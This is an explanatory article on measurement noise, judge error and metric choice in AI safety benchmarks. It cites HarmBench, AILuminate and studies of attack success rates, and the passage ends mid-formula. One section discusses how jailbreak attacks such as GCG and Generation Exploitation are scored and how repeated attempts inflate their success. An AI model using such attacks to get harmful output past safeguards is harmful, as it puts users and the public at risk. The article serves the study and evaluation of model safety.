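# Choosing metrics and aggregation rules for AI safety benchmarks when results are noisy

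## What a safety benchmark score is and where its noise comes from

A safety benchmark is a standard test of how often an AI model produces harmful output. It consists of a list of prompts, mostly requests that a model should refuse, and a procedure for grading the replies. HarmBench, for example, is a public collection of harmful requests. AILuminate, from the industry consortium MLCommons, covers twelve hazard categories such as hate speech, self-harm and violent crime. The score is usually a single percentage, either the share of prompts that drew a harmful reply or the share that drew a safe one, which people use to compare models.

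A benchmark score comes from a finite sample of prompts. A different set of equally suitable prompts would have given a different score, and so would a second run of the same set, because language models pick their words partly at random. An evaluator can reduce this variation by scoring or averaging differently, but the steadier score is often a worse measure of what the evaluator wanted to know. Much of the difficulty in choosing a metric comes from this tradeoff.

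### From one response to a headline rate

Suppose a benchmark has 500 prompts, 50 in each of ten hazard categories, and an evaluator runs twelve models on it. A model's true harmful-response rate, over the whole population of prompts that the 500 represent, is 5%.

One of the 500 prompts asks for an email that tricks a bank's customers into giving up their passwords, and the model under test writes it. The evaluator passes the prompt and the response to a *judge*, an automated grader that is usually a language model, and the judge labels the response harmful. The *metric* is the rule that turns a response into a number. Here it gives a 1 for "harmful" and a 0 for "safe". The evaluator could have picked another metric, such as one that gives half a point for a partial answer, or one that gives a 1 if any of several responses to the same prompt is harmful.

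After the last prompt, the evaluator has 500 ones and zeros and needs an *estimator*, a formula that turns them into an estimate of the *target quantity*, which is what the evaluator set out to learn. If the target is the harmful-response rate, the obvious estimator is the average. *The Tokens Strike Back* (2026), a paper on a method for making generated text safer, applies it to HarmBench by averaging 0/1 labels over 100 prompts with three responses each. For harmful requests, this average is called the attack success rate (ASR).

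The plain average also involves an *aggregation rule*, a way of combining scores over attempts, categories or benchmarks. Here, the rule gives the ten categories equal weight. An evaluator most concerned about the weakest category could report that category's score instead. To check whether any of these choices was a good one, the evaluator needs to compare the result with a *reference score*, the best available approximation to the target quantity, such as one based on careful human labels or a far larger sample.

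The judge makes mistakes of its own. Its *sensitivity* is the share of harmful responses that it labels harmful, and its *specificity* is the share of safe responses that it labels safe. Suppose, again as illustration, a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 98%. Out of 1,000 responses at a true rate of 5%, 50 are harmful and the judge catches 45 of them; 950 are safe and it wrongly flags 19. The evaluator sees 64 harmful labels and reports 6.4%. Most of the error comes from the small failure rate on safe responses, because there are so many of them. (An evaluator who knows both figures can correct for them, which is a subject of its own.)

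### Prompt noise and response noise

For now, we assume that the judge labels every response correctly. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) treats a benchmark's prompts as a random sample from a large, unseen population of possible prompts. The score on prompt $i$ is then $s_i = x_i + \epsilon_i$, where $x_i$ is the average score the model would get on that prompt over endless repeats, and $\epsilon_i$ is the random difference between that average and the score of the one response it gave. On a safety benchmark, $x_i$ is the model's harmful-response rate on the prompt, which is 0 for a request it always refuses and might be 0.3 for one it refuses only some of the time.

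By the law of total variance, a standard identity in probability, the variances of the two parts add up:

$$\mathrm{Var}(s) = \mathrm{Var}(x) + \mathbb{E}[\sigma_i^2]$$

where $\sigma_i^2$ is the variance of the response score on prompt $i$. Call $\mathrm{Var}(x)$ the prompt noise. It exists because some prompts are more dangerous than others and the evaluator might have drawn a different lot. Call $\mathbb{E}[\sigma_i^2]$ the response noise. If the evaluator collects $K$ responses to each of $n$ prompts and averages them, the *standard error*, the typical size of the sampling noise in the estimate, is

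$$\mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{Var}(x) + \mathbb{E}[\sigma_i^2]/K}{n}}$$

More responses shrink only the second term. More prompts shrink both.

In the illustration, a 0/1 score with a mean of 5% has a variance of 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.0475. Let the prompts' own rates have a variance of 0.0095, which leaves 0.038 for response noise. The standard errors, in percentage points, are then:

| Responses per prompt | The 500 prompts are a sample | The 500 prompts are all that matters |
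|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.97 | 0.87 |
| 10 | 0.52 | 0.28 |
| No limit | 0.44 | 0 |

The estimate falls within one standard error of the true value about two-thirds of the time and within two about 95% of the time, as Murray and Onken (2020) put it in *w2d error bars*, a set of lecture notes. With one response per prompt, then, an observed 5% is compatible with anything from about 3.1% to 6.9%. (The rule relies on a reasonably large number of harmful responses and breaks down when the count is near zero.)

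The right-hand column of the table is for an evaluator who cares only about these 500 prompts, such as a company with a list of requests that its product must refuse. The list is fixed, so prompt noise drops out of the calculation and only response noise remains. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), calls this target *benchmark accuracy* and distinguishes it from *generalized accuracy*. ExecutiveGov, a trade news site, describes benchmark accuracy as performance on a fixed set of questions. Generalized accuracy is performance across a broader population of similar questions. Most safety claims are about the broader population, so the left-hand column is the usual one.

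Ten responses to each of 500 prompts give a standard error of 0.52 points. One response to each of 5,000 different prompts would give 0.31 points with the same number of responses. New prompts are therefore the better choice whenever the evaluator can get them, although a good new prompt can cost much more than another call to the model. How quickly repeated responses stop helping depends on the split between the two kinds of noise. In Miller's example, the questions' success rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Compared with one answer per question, two cut the variance by a third, four cut it by half, and no number can cut it by more than two-thirds. In the 500-prompt illustration, that limit is 80%.

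An evaluator does not need to know the split to compute the total. With $s_i$ as the score on prompt $i$, averaged over its responses if there are several, the simple standard error is

$$\mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i}(s_i-\bar{s})^2}$$

and for single 0/1 labels this is very nearly $\sqrt{\bar{s}(1-\bar{s})/n}$. To learn the split, the evaluator needs at least two responses per prompt, and some care. The variance of the prompt averages still contains a $1/K$ share of the response noise. With ten responses per prompt in the illustration it would come out at 0.0133, some 40% above the true 0.0095, until the evaluator subtracts that share.

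Miller advises against reducing response noise by lowering the temperature, the setting that controls how much randomness goes into the model's choice of words. Suppose a model's success rates on a set of true/false questions are spread evenly from 0 to 1. At temperature zero the model always gives its likelier answer, so every success rate becomes 0 or 1. This removes the response noise but triples the variance between questions, from 1/12 to 1/4, and repeating the questions can't reduce that variance. In other cases, lowering the temperature changes the average score, so the evaluator gets a precise estimate of how the model performs at a setting nobody will use in deployment.

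Response noise on real safety prompts is considerable. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) ran four open-weight models of 7 to 12 billion parameters on 876 harmful prompts under 20 settings each (four temperatures times five random seeds). Depending on the model, 18–28% of the prompts changed label at least once among refusal, partial answer and full compliance. Some of these changes came from varying the temperature, but 12–24% of prompts still changed label across the five seeds when the temperature was fixed at 1.0. Even at temperature zero, 5–12% did, which Larsen attributes to floating-point effects on the hardware and inconsistency in the judge. For one of the models, Llama 3.1 8B, a single response at temperature 1.0 matched the many-sample label 90.3% of the time. The resulting errors affect the headline rate less than a verdict on a single prompt, because errors in opposite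 directions offset each other in the average.

Scores also vary when a whole benchmark is rerun. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) ran SORRY-Bench, a set of unsafe requests, five times on the same models and found that scores varied enough for chance to change a researcher's interpretation of the result. *When No Benchmark Exists* (2026) reports that for safe models, the score from one run differed from the ten-run average by an average of 8.3 points on a 100-point scale, and the score from nine runs by only 0.9 points, though I would not rely on the second figure.

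The nine runs appear to be taken from the same ten, and leaving out one run in ten shrinks the gap about ninefold whatever the data. The average of nine new runs would typically differ from the long-run average by a little under 3 points.

Prompt noise comes from the wording of a request as well as its subject. *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity* (2026) reworded harmful prompts by machine-translating them into another language and back, and by mixing languages within a sentence. Across five models, 5–13% of the prompts that drew a safe response in their original wording drew an unsafe one in at least one rewording. Repeating the original wording five times at temperature zero produced no new unsafe responses in 370 cases, so repeats alone would not have revealed the problem. *Brittlebench* (2026) splits the variance into differences between items,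 between wordings of an item, and between runs.

### Related prompts

An evaluator might respond by adding paraphrases. Suppose the 500 prompts of the illustration are really 100 requests in five wordings each. A model that gives in to one wording is likelier to give in to the other four, so the 500 scores carry less information than 500 unrelated ones, and the simple formula gives too small an error. Miller's remedy is the clustered standard error. It adds up the deviations from the average within each family $c$ before squaring them, so that wordings which fail together widen the error:

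$$\mathrm{SE}_{\text{clustered}} = \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{\sum_{c}\Big(\sum_{i \in c}(s_i-\bar{s})\Big)^2}$$

When all families have $m$ members and any two members of a family have correlation $\rho$, the correction multiplies the simple error by $\sqrt{1+(m-1)\rho}$. For families of five with a correlation of 0.3, this factor is $\sqrt{2.2}$, or about 1.5, so the error grows from 0.97 to about 1.45 points.

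Miller computed clustered and simple standard errors for Anthropic models on three public benchmarks. On DROP, where many reading-comprehension questions share a passage, the clustered error was 1.34 and the simple error was 0.44, a ratio of about three. The ratio was 1.88 on MGSM, which repeats the same school maths problems in several languages, and only 1.10 on RACE-H, another reading test. An evaluator can find out which of these a new benchmark resembles only by computing both errors from its data.

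Repeated responses to one prompt also form a family. Pooling the 5,000 responses in the illustration and treating them as independent gives an error of 0.31 points, when the right figure is 0.52. *The Tokens Strike Back* avoids this mistake with a bootstrap, which measures noise by redrawing the data many times. It redraws prompts and keeps all three responses to each prompt together. The ten hazard categories don't need this correction because they are not a random draw of families. The evaluator chose them on purpose and would choose the same ten again.

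### Comparing two models

A score matters mostly next to another model's score. If two models each have a standard error of 0.97 points and took separate sets of prompts, the error of the difference between them is $\sqrt{0.97^2+0.97^2}$, about 1.4 points. When both models answer the same prompts, the evaluator can do better by taking the difference prompt by prompt:

$$\mathrm{SE}_{A-B} = \sqrt{\mathrm{SE}_A^2 + \mathrm{SE}_B^2 - 2r\,\mathrm{SE}_A\,\mathrm{SE}_B}$$

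where $r$ is the correlation between the two models' scores. An unlucky draw of dangerous prompts hurts both models, and the subtraction removes the part they share. A correlation of 0.5 cuts the error from 1.4 to 0.97 points. Course notes from the University of Edinburgh give an extreme case: a method that beats another by 0.1 on every one of 1,000 test cases is surely better, even if each method's own error bar is 0.5 wide.

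The correlations of 0.3 within families and 0.5 between models are too high for a prompt noise of 0.0095. Two responses to a prompt, or to two wordings of it, share only the request, so the correlation between their scores can't exceed the prompt noise's share of the total variance, which is 0.0095 out of 0.0475, or 0.2. Correlations of 0.3 and 0.5 need a prompt noise of at least 0.014 and 0.024 respectively, which means prompts that divide more sharply into safe and dangerous. At a correlation of 0.2, pairing reduces the error only to 1.23 points. Pairing helps far more when each model's scores on a prompt are averaged first. With ten responses per prompt from each model, and two models that have the same rate on every prompt, the error is 0.39 points paired and 0.73 unpaired.

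Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, computed the paired error for every pair of models on a range of benchmarks. (Wang calls prompt noise "data noise" and response noise "prediction noise".) For models of similar accuracy $p$ with one answer per question, the variance of the difference was close to $p(1-p)$, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.5 in the formula above. Wang explains this with a model in which most questions are answered correctly nearly always or almost never, with success rates following a Beta$(p, 1-p)$ distribution. When $p$ is 5%, that distribution has a variance of 0.024, the value required in the paired example.

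Wang also found that response noise usually exceeds prompt noise once the comparison is paired. On MATH500, a set of 500 maths problems with about 1,000 answers per problem from each model, response noise was around twice as large. On HumanEval, a coding test of 164 problems, two typical models near 50% accuracy must differ by 12 points to pass the usual significance test without pairing or averaging. Pairing or averaging alone lowers the required difference to 8 points, and using both lowers it to 2–4. On the code-reasoning test CRUXEval, response noise made up most of the noise at a temperature of 0.8 and prompt noise did at 0.2, but the total was about the same.

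The companion website, *Measuring all the noises of LLM evals* (2026), lists figures for 150 models on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software-repair tasks. The paired error is 1.9 points in total and 0.22 from the choice of tasks alone. The 0.22 may be unreliable because the leaderboard data in Wang's paper had one answer per task, which was enough to estimate only the total, and the site doesn't correct for related tasks. A larger concern is that these results may not apply to safety benchmarks. Wang's benchmarks score correct answers, often at middling accuracy, and noise may follow a different pattern for harmful responses that occur 5% of the time. An evaluator can check this by drawing a few responses per prompt from two models and computing the correlation.

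The same quantities determine how small a difference a benchmark can detect. Under Miller's formula, the smallest difference that a test will find 80% of the time, with a 5% risk of a false alarm, is 2.8 times the standard error of the difference. In the illustration, where the base rate is 5%, that is 2.7 points with a correlation of 0.5 and 3.9 points without pairing. A model would need to be less than half as harmful as its rival before the benchmark could reliably tell them apart. *evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026) describes a Python library that does the paired and clustered calculations from a table of scores per prompt and also adjusts for comparing many models at once.

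### Bias, variance and mean squared error

Every formula so far concerns the scatter of an estimate. An estimate can also be off in the same direction every time. The *bias* of an estimator is the difference between its average over endless repeats of the whole exercise and the target quantity. Its *variance* is the average squared distance from its own average, which is the standard error squared. *Mean squared error* is the average squared distance from the target, and it combines the two:

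$$\text{mean squared error} = \text{bias}^2 + \text{variance}$$

It allows an evaluator to compare a steady estimator that is slightly off with an accurate one that jumps about.

The judge from the illustration, which turns 5% into 6.4%, has a bias of 1.4 percentage points. With 500 prompts, the standard error is 1.09 points and the root mean squared error is about 1.8 points. With 5,000 prompts, the standard error falls to 0.35 points, but the root mean squared error only falls to 1.44 points. With a perfect judge and 500 prompts, it would be 0.97 points.

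Real judges can be further off than that. *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (2026) gave one judge model twelve differently worded sets of grading instructions. The harmful-response rate of one model under test, DeepSeek V3, ranged from 13.3% to 37.5%. Across the six models tested, most of the variation came from rewording that kept the structure of the instructions the same. At most one of DeepSeek V3's rates can be right, but their standard errors would not include the judge's mistakes, because the formulas treat the labels as correct. On AILuminate, where each item is a prompt and the response to it, and 94% of items are safe, *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) found that the choice of judge model was the largest source of variance in the ratings. Differences between items in the same hazard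 category accounted for 20.8% of the variance.

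## Deciding what the score must estimate and what decision it serves

The judge in the illustration gives a score of 6.4% to a model whose true harmful-response rate is 5%. A buyer choosing between models can often tolerate that error, because the judge inflates every model's score by about the same amount. The error is a bigger problem for a developer who has promised a rate of no more than 5%, because the model meets that limit but appears to exceed it. An evaluator therefore can't say which metric is best before deciding what the score must estimate and what decision depends on it.

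### Ranking models, testing a limit and detecting a change

Suppose a buyer wants the safest of the twelve models. Picking one that is much worse than the best would be a serious mistake, but confusing two nearly equal models does little harm. With 500 prompts, one response to each and a correlation of 0.5 between the models' scores, a model with a true rate of 5.5% scores better than one at 5% about 30% of the time, while a model at 8% does so less than 1% of the time.

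The judge's mistakes matter little here, provided that it makes them at the same rate on every model. With a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 98%, a true rate $p$ gives an expected score of

$$0.90\,p + 0.02\,(1-p) = 0.02 + 0.88\,p$$

The expected score rises with $p$, so it ranks the models correctly. True rates of 3%, 5% and 8% give expected scores of 4.6%, 6.4% and 9.0%. The only loss is that the differences between models shrink by 12%, which makes them a little harder to detect in the noise.

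The same judge makes a test against a 5% limit unreliable. A model with a true rate of 4% should pass, but its expected score is 5.5%, and it would score above 5% in about two-thirds of 500-prompt runs. With 5,000 prompts, it would score above 5% in 94% of runs, because more data reduces the noise but not the bias. With a perfect judge, this model would exceed the limit in about one in ten 500-prompt runs and almost never with 5,000 prompts.

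Bias in the other direction is more dangerous. If a judge never flags a safe response but misses 30% of the harmful ones, a model with a true rate of 7% scores 4.9% on average and will often pass a 5% limit. For a release decision, wrongly clearing a model usually does more harm than wrongly holding one back, so the score should have to fall well below the limit. If the evaluator accepts a 5% risk of clearing a model whose true rate is exactly 5%, then even with a perfect judge, a model can give at most 16 harmful responses to the 500 prompts, or 3.2%, and still pass. Under this rule, a model with a true rate of 3% fails about a third of the time.

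When a developer compares a new version of a model with the old one, a constant bias again cancels in the subtraction, but the changes of interest are often small. If retraining raises the harmful-response rate from 5% to 6.5%, a paired test on the 500 prompts detects the rise only about 30% of the time, at the usual 5% risk of a false alarm. A missed deterioration reaches users, whereas a false alarm may require only a rerun, so the developer might reasonably accept more false alarms. The developer also has to keep the judge and its instructions fixed because, as the DeepSeek V3 results showed, rewording those instructions can move a measured rate by far more than most changes between versions would.

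### When attack success rates are comparable

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, argue that many published comparisons of attack success rates fail for reasons unrelated to sampling noise. They say researchers who compare attacks often make a mistake similar to calling a new drug better because more patients were alive after two years on it than after three years on the old one.

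They give two conditions that together make a comparison meaningful. *Conceptual coherence* requires that it make sense to compare the two target quantities, given the claim. *Measurement validity* requires that each attack success rate accurately measure its target quantity.

To define that quantity they use a *probabilistic threat model* with three parts, $(s, \mathcal{D}, \mathcal{C})$. The function $s$ is the true success criterion, which gives a 1 if a response to a request really is undesirable and a 0 otherwise. The distribution $\mathcal{D}$ describes the population of harmful requests. The conditions $\mathcal{C}$ cover what the attacker knows and can do. If an attack rewrites a request $P$ as $\tau(P)$ and sends it once to a system $L$, the target quantity is

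$$\alpha = \Pr_{P \sim \mathcal{D}}\big[\,s(L(\tau(P));\,P) = 1\,\big]$$

In practice, the evaluator uses a judge in place of $s$ and a list of prompts in place of $\mathcal{D}$. ASR@N, which counts a request as successful if any of several attempts succeeds, changes $\alpha$ itself.

One of their examples of a failed comparison depends on that rule. Huang and colleagues reported an ASR of 89% for their attack, Generation Exploitation, against 31% for GCG, an established attack, on the 13-billion-parameter chat version of Llama 2. Generation Exploitation drew 392 responses to each request, eight under each of 49 sampling settings, and a scoring model picked the most promising one. GCG drew only one response per request. A request with a 1% chance of success on each attempt has a 98% chance of at least one success in 392, so the two ASRs are little evidence of which attack is stronger. Chouldechova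 and colleagues suggest giving GCG 392 tries as well, drawn from the 500 versions of each prompt that it generates as it runs.

They also sent each of 160 unmodified requests 50 times to the smaller 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model, at a temperature of 2.0, and 83% of the requests got at least one successful response. In an earlier study by Chu and colleagues, the best of 17 purpose-built attacks reached 88% on Llama 2 with about 50 attempts. The two studies used different judges, so the figures are only roughly comparable, but much of that attack's apparent success could have come from repeated attempts.

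Many of those 160 requests were not harmful. One asked for tips on using adult dating apps. Chouldechova and colleagues found only one request out of ten in the political category where complying would clearly break OpenAI's policy. A high ASR on such a list may show only that a model answers reasonable questions.

The judge's error rates can also differ between models. In a worked example from Chouldechova and colleagues, two systems both have a true success rate of 50% and the judge is right 80% of the time on each, yet the expected ASRs are 46% and 60%. These figures imply a sensitivity of 76% and a specificity of 84% on one system, and 90% and 70% on the other, so equal accuracy doesn't make the scores comparable. At the low rates of the 500-prompt illustration, even a small difference in specificity matters. If specificity is 98% for one model and 96% for another, two models with a true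 rate of 5% score 6.4% and 8.3%. Error rates have differed between real models too. The developers of one attack noticed that their judges often labelled a particular safe behaviour of Claude 2.1 as harmful, a mistake they rarely saw on other models. Chouldechova and colleagues recommend reporting the judge's error rates separately for each model and each attack.

There are several arguments for simple comparisons. The paper accepts descriptive statements such as "Attack A succeeded more often than attack B on these prompts, under this judge", and it exempts red teaming that only looks for examples of failure. A benchmark that gives twelve models the same prompts, number of attempts and judge has also removed the most obvious mismatches. Badly chosen prompts then affect every model, although not necessarily by the same amount.

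A poor judge can also be enough to rank two models when their scores are far apart. Suppose the evaluator knows only that the judge's sensitivity is at least 80% and its specificity at least 95% on every model. Ignoring sampling noise, a model that scores 30% must have a true rate of at least 26%, and one that scores 6% can have a true rate of at most 7.5%, so the first model's true rate is higher. These bounds would not be enough to rank two models whose scores differ by two points.

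Mismatched target quantities sometimes still allow a conclusion, although the paper calls comparable ones a necessary condition. If GCG had won with one attempt against the other attack's 392, it would have been the stronger attack whether both had one attempt or both had 392, since extra attempts can only raise a success rate. In fact the attack with 392 attempts won, so the result doesn't show which is stronger. The defender's argument holds for wide gaps under a shared procedure, but the leading models on a safety benchmark are often only a few points apart, and in those cases the evaluator needs error rates for each model.

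### Differences of procedure that no error bar covers

A standard error doesn't show how a score would change under a different procedure. The US and UK AI safety institutes and Singapore's Digital Trust Centre ran the same maths test, GSM8K, on the same model and got different results. They traced the difference to how each extracted answers from the output and the response length each allowed, according to *I Used Safety Benchmarks to Test Agentic Scaffolding*, a post about an earlier version of a study by David Gringras.

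In the current version of that study, Gringras (2026), in *Safety Under Scaffolding*, measured the effect of answer format. He took 220 items and put each to five models as a multiple-choice question and as an open-ended one. The models were Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.2, Llama 4 Maverick, DeepSeek V3.2 and Mistral Large 2. Each answered every item in two ways, once through a single call and once through three calls whose answers a fourth call combined, for 4,400 records in all. This is the share of safe or correct answers, pooled over models:

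| Test | Items | Multiple choice | Open-ended | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy (agreeing with the user's stated opinion) | 70 | 33.7% | 53.3% | +19.6 |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 30 | 79.3% | 85.0% | +5.7 |
| BBQ (social bias) | 60 | 94.3% | 99.2% | +4.8 |
| Facts about AI (control) | 10 | 77.0% | 76.0% | −1.0 |
| MMLU (general knowledge, control) | 50 | 85.4% | 76.2% | −9.2 |

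On the three safety tests, changing the format shifted the score by roughly 5 to 20 points. A program extracted the multiple-choice answers and a language model judged the open-ended ones, so the shift could come from the models' behaviour, the scoring or both. The earlier post argued that lenient scoring wasn't the cause, because a lenient judge should have raised the control scores too. The current paper allows that the judge's errors might differ from test to test. It also corrects the BBQ result. The post reported a multiple-choice score of 83.0% and a gap of 16.2 points, and the corrected gap is 4.8 points.

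On sycophancy, the format shifted the models' scores by different amounts, which changed their ranking. GPT-5.2 went from 57.1% to 60.0%, while Opus 4.6 went from 42.1% to 75.0% and took the lead. Each of these 15-point leads rests on 70 items and is only about two standard errors wide. The 30-point difference between the two models' shifts is stronger evidence that the format affects them differently, at more than 2.5 standard errors even if the two responses to each item count as one. These two models had the smallest and largest shifts of the five, which exaggerates the contrast somewhat. Adding thousands of items would narrow the error bars around both sets of scores, but the two formats would still give different results.

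The scoring rule can also affect results within a single format. Gringras scored refusals with a language model and found that a keyword classifier would have created, reversed or overstated four of his five exploratory findings. An evaluator can either commit to the procedure that best matches the intended use, or run several plausible procedures and report the spread of results.

Readers often can't see these differences because benchmarks with different procedures use the same names for their scores. *AISafetyBenchExplorer* (Solanke, 2026) catalogues 195 safety benchmarks released between 2018 and 2026 and records how each defines its metrics. Some attack-success measures count every successful jailbreak, some count repeated uses of one strategy only once, and others grade the severity of the result. A "safety score" is a strict test of withholding forbidden information in NESSiE, an equally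 weighted average in CASTLE and a weighted medical score in MedSafetyBench. A high refusal rate is good on a set of harmful requests but bad on OR-Bench, which measures refusals of safe ones. Some composite scores weight their components equally, while others weight them by domain or difficulty.

NESSiE also has a metric that credits a model only if it both withholds forbidden information and provides permitted information on a matching task. A model that refuses everything gets a perfect score on safety alone but zero on this joint metric. Solanke's catalogue shows that the same label can have different definitions, but it does not measure how often this happens.

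### What to state in advance

In January 2026 NIST released the first public draft of AI 800-2, its recommended practices for automated benchmarks, which puts these decisions at the start of an evaluation. The accompanying announcement, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, lists three stages, which are defining objectives and selecting benchmarks, running the evaluation, and analysing and reporting the results. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) goes through the individual practices. The draft notes that assessments of high-stakes risks may focus on best-case or worst-case behaviour. It also warns that the statistical analysis may not account for factors such as prompt format.

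The Princeton researchers want the draft to treat reliability as a separate objective. Two models can have the same average score when one always fails the same tasks and the other fails different tasks each time. A developer can target the first model's known failures, but an average over single runs doesn't show which kind of model the developer has.

*Best Practice*, published in July 2026 by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, gives a fuller list. The Network, a group of government bodies, has ten members, including the US, the UK and the European Union. It asks evaluators to state why they are testing, give an operational definition of what they are measuring, and name what they leave out. They should justify the metric and document how they combine repeated trials of one item, since a mean over trials measures something different from success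 in at least one of $k$ trials. The Network suggests a mean for typical behaviour and a worst-case statistic for risk assessment. It also recommends checking automated judges against human labels and choosing the number of items with a power analysis, which calculates how small a difference the test can detect.

The Network regards *preregistration* as best practice and defines it as agreeing on the objectives and methods before collecting data. It also has the evaluators review and approve the planned experiments and a draft report before they gain access to the model. Its document mainly concerns tests of capability and explicitly excludes red teaming, refusal tests and tests of how a model tends to behave. NIST's draft has a similar focus. Evaluating harmful responses therefore falls outside the main scope of this advice, but the items above apply to those evaluations as well as to capability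 tests.

For the illustrative benchmark, suppose a company is choosing one of the twelve models for a public chat assistant. Its specification could read as follows:

| Item | What the evaluator writes down before the first run |
|---|---|
| Decision | Choose one of twelve models. The costly error is choosing a model more than 3 points worse than the safest. |
| Target quantity | The probability that the model gives a harmful response to one attempt at a request from the population below. |
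| Population | Single-message requests in English for harmful help, in ten hazard categories that count equally. Leave out jailbreaks and long conversations. |
| Success criterion | A response is harmful if it gives usable help with the harm. A refusal, or a general warning without usable help, is safe. Two human reviewers settle doubtful cases. |
| Conditions | Fixed model versions, the assistant's own system prompt and temperature, open-ended replies of up to 1,000 tokens. |
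| Sample and metric | 500 prompts, 50 per category, with one response each. Score 1 for harmful and 0 for safe. |
| Judge | One fixed judge model and set of instructions. For each model, humans relabel every response that the judge flags and a random 100 of the rest. |
| Estimator and aggregation rule | The plain average of the 500 scores. Weighting categories by prevalence or severity would change the target quantity. |
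| Rule for deciding | Choose the model with the lowest rate, after correcting for the judge if its error rates differ between models. |
| Uncertainty | Report the paired difference between the chosen model and each of the other eleven, with a 95% interval. |

If the company had instead promised a harmful-response rate below 5%, it would have to correct every score for the judge's errors, even if those errors were the same on all twelve models. It would then clear a model only if the upper end of the interval around the corrected rate fell below 5%.

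## Why the best metric changes with sample size

The specification above scores a response 1 if it offers usable help with the harm and 0 otherwise. At a true rate of 5%, about 475 of a model's 500 responses score 0, whether the model refused outright or stopped just short of usable help. A metric with more levels would distinguish these responses and often rank the models more consistently, but it would no longer measure the harmful-response rate. Which effect matters more depends on the number of prompts.

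### Binary, graded and probability-based scores

The 0/1 label is a *binary* score. A *graded* score gives partial credit, such as half a point for a response that contains some of the harmful content but not enough to act on. Suppose, as illustration, that three models respond like this:

| Model | Usable help | Partial answer | Binary score | Graded score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 4% | 15% | 4.0 | 11.5 |
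| Y | 6% | 25% | 6.0 | 18.5 |
| Z | 1% | 30% | 1.0 | 16.0 |

X and Y differ by 2 points on the binary score and 7 points on the graded one. A single response's score has a standard deviation of about 22 points on the binary scale and 28 on the graded scale, so the graded score needs only about an eighth as many prompts to tell X from Y. But the graded score ranks X as safer than Z, even though Z's harmful-response rate is a quarter of X's, and more prompts would only make the evaluator more confident in this wrong order.

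The graded score is a *surrogate measure* of the harmful-response rate, meaning a less noisy stand-in for it. It would be a direct measure if the evaluator had chosen average severity as the target.

For a *probability-based* score, the evaluator picks a fixed text, such as the opening of a compliant answer, and computes the probability that the model assigns to it after each prompt. This involves no sampling, so the same prompt always gives the same number, apart from small hardware effects, and only prompt noise remains. The method requires access to the model's word probabilities, which developers of closed models often withhold. It can also miss compliance, because a model that is unlikely to produce the chosen text may still comply in other words.

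### How noise lowers the quality of a surrogate

*Choosing a Proxy Metric from Past Experiments* (Tripuraneni, Richardson et al., 2023) gives a formula for the tradeoff. The formula was developed for A/B tests, in which a company tries a product change on a random group of users and compares them with the rest. The company may care most about a long-term outcome that is slow to react and hard to measure, so it bases its decisions on a faster measure, called a surrogate. The paper defines a surrogate's quality as the correlation between its *measured* value and the *true* value of the long-term outcome, because the company acts on the first to improve the second.

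For a benchmark, let $T$ be a model's true harmful-response rate and $S$ the surrogate score it would get on endless prompts. With $n$ prompts, the evaluator observes $\hat{S} = S + e$, where the sampling noise $e$ averages zero and has variance $v/n$. Across models, the noise is unrelated to $T$ and $S$. It therefore leaves the covariance with the target unchanged but increases the variance of the score:

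$$\mathrm{Cov}(T,\hat{S}) = \mathrm{Cov}(T,S), \qquad \mathrm{Var}(\hat{S}) = \mathrm{Var}(S) + \frac{v}{n}$$

Dividing the covariance by the two standard deviations gives the quality:

$$\mathrm{corr}(T,\hat{S}) = \frac{\mathrm{corr}(T,S)}{\sqrt{1 + \dfrac{v/n}{\mathrm{Var}(S)}}}$$

The numerator is the noise-free correlation, which measures how closely the surrogate would follow the target with unlimited prompts. Errors lower it if they differ between models and extra prompts don't remove them, as when a judge flags one model's safe responses more often than another's. A judge with the same error rates on every model doesn't lower it. The formula therefore suits choosing one model out of twelve, but mean squared error is the better guide for testing a model against a 5% limit.

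In the denominator, $v/n$ is the squared standard error and $\mathrm{Var}(S)$ is the spread of the models' true scores. Only the squared standard error depends on the number of prompts, $n$. The spread and the noise-free correlation depend on the metric and the set of models. As $n$ grows, the ratio of the squared standard error to the spread shrinks towards zero, and the quality rises towards the noise-free correlation, which it can't exceed.

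The quality also has a more concrete meaning. If the true and measured scores follow a joint normal distribution, the chance that the surrogate puts two randomly chosen models in the right order is

$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{\arcsin(\mathrm{quality})}{\pi}$$

Tripuraneni and colleagues derive the equivalent result for the sign of a product change's effect. The probability of ordering two models correctly is 50% at a quality of 0 and 100% at a quality of 1. This probability equals the expected *decision accuracy*, the share of model pairs in the right order.

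### A crossover near 420 prompts

This example uses two invented metrics. Metric A is the binary harm label, with a noise-free correlation of 0.95 and a noise-to-signal variance ratio of $400/n$. Metric B is a graded or probability-based score, with a noise-free correlation of 0.70 and a ratio of $25/n$.

In the running illustration, a single 0/1 score has a variance of 0.0475, so a ratio of $400/n$ means that the twelve models' true rates have a standard deviation of about 1.1 percentage points. Metric A falls short of 1 because the judge's error rates differ slightly between models.

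| Prompts | Quality of A | Quality of B | Pairs A orders correctly | Pairs B orders correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.42 | 0.63 | 64% | 72% |
| 420 | 0.68 | 0.68 | 74% | 74% |
| 500 | 0.71 | 0.68 | 75% | 74% |
| 5,000 | 0.91 | 0.70 | 87% | 75% |

Metric B is nearly as good as it will ever be at 100 prompts, and multiplying the prompts by fifty adds three percentage points to its decision accuracy. Metric A gains 23 points. Writing $\rho$ for a metric's noise-free correlation and $k/n$ for its variance ratio, the two qualities are equal at

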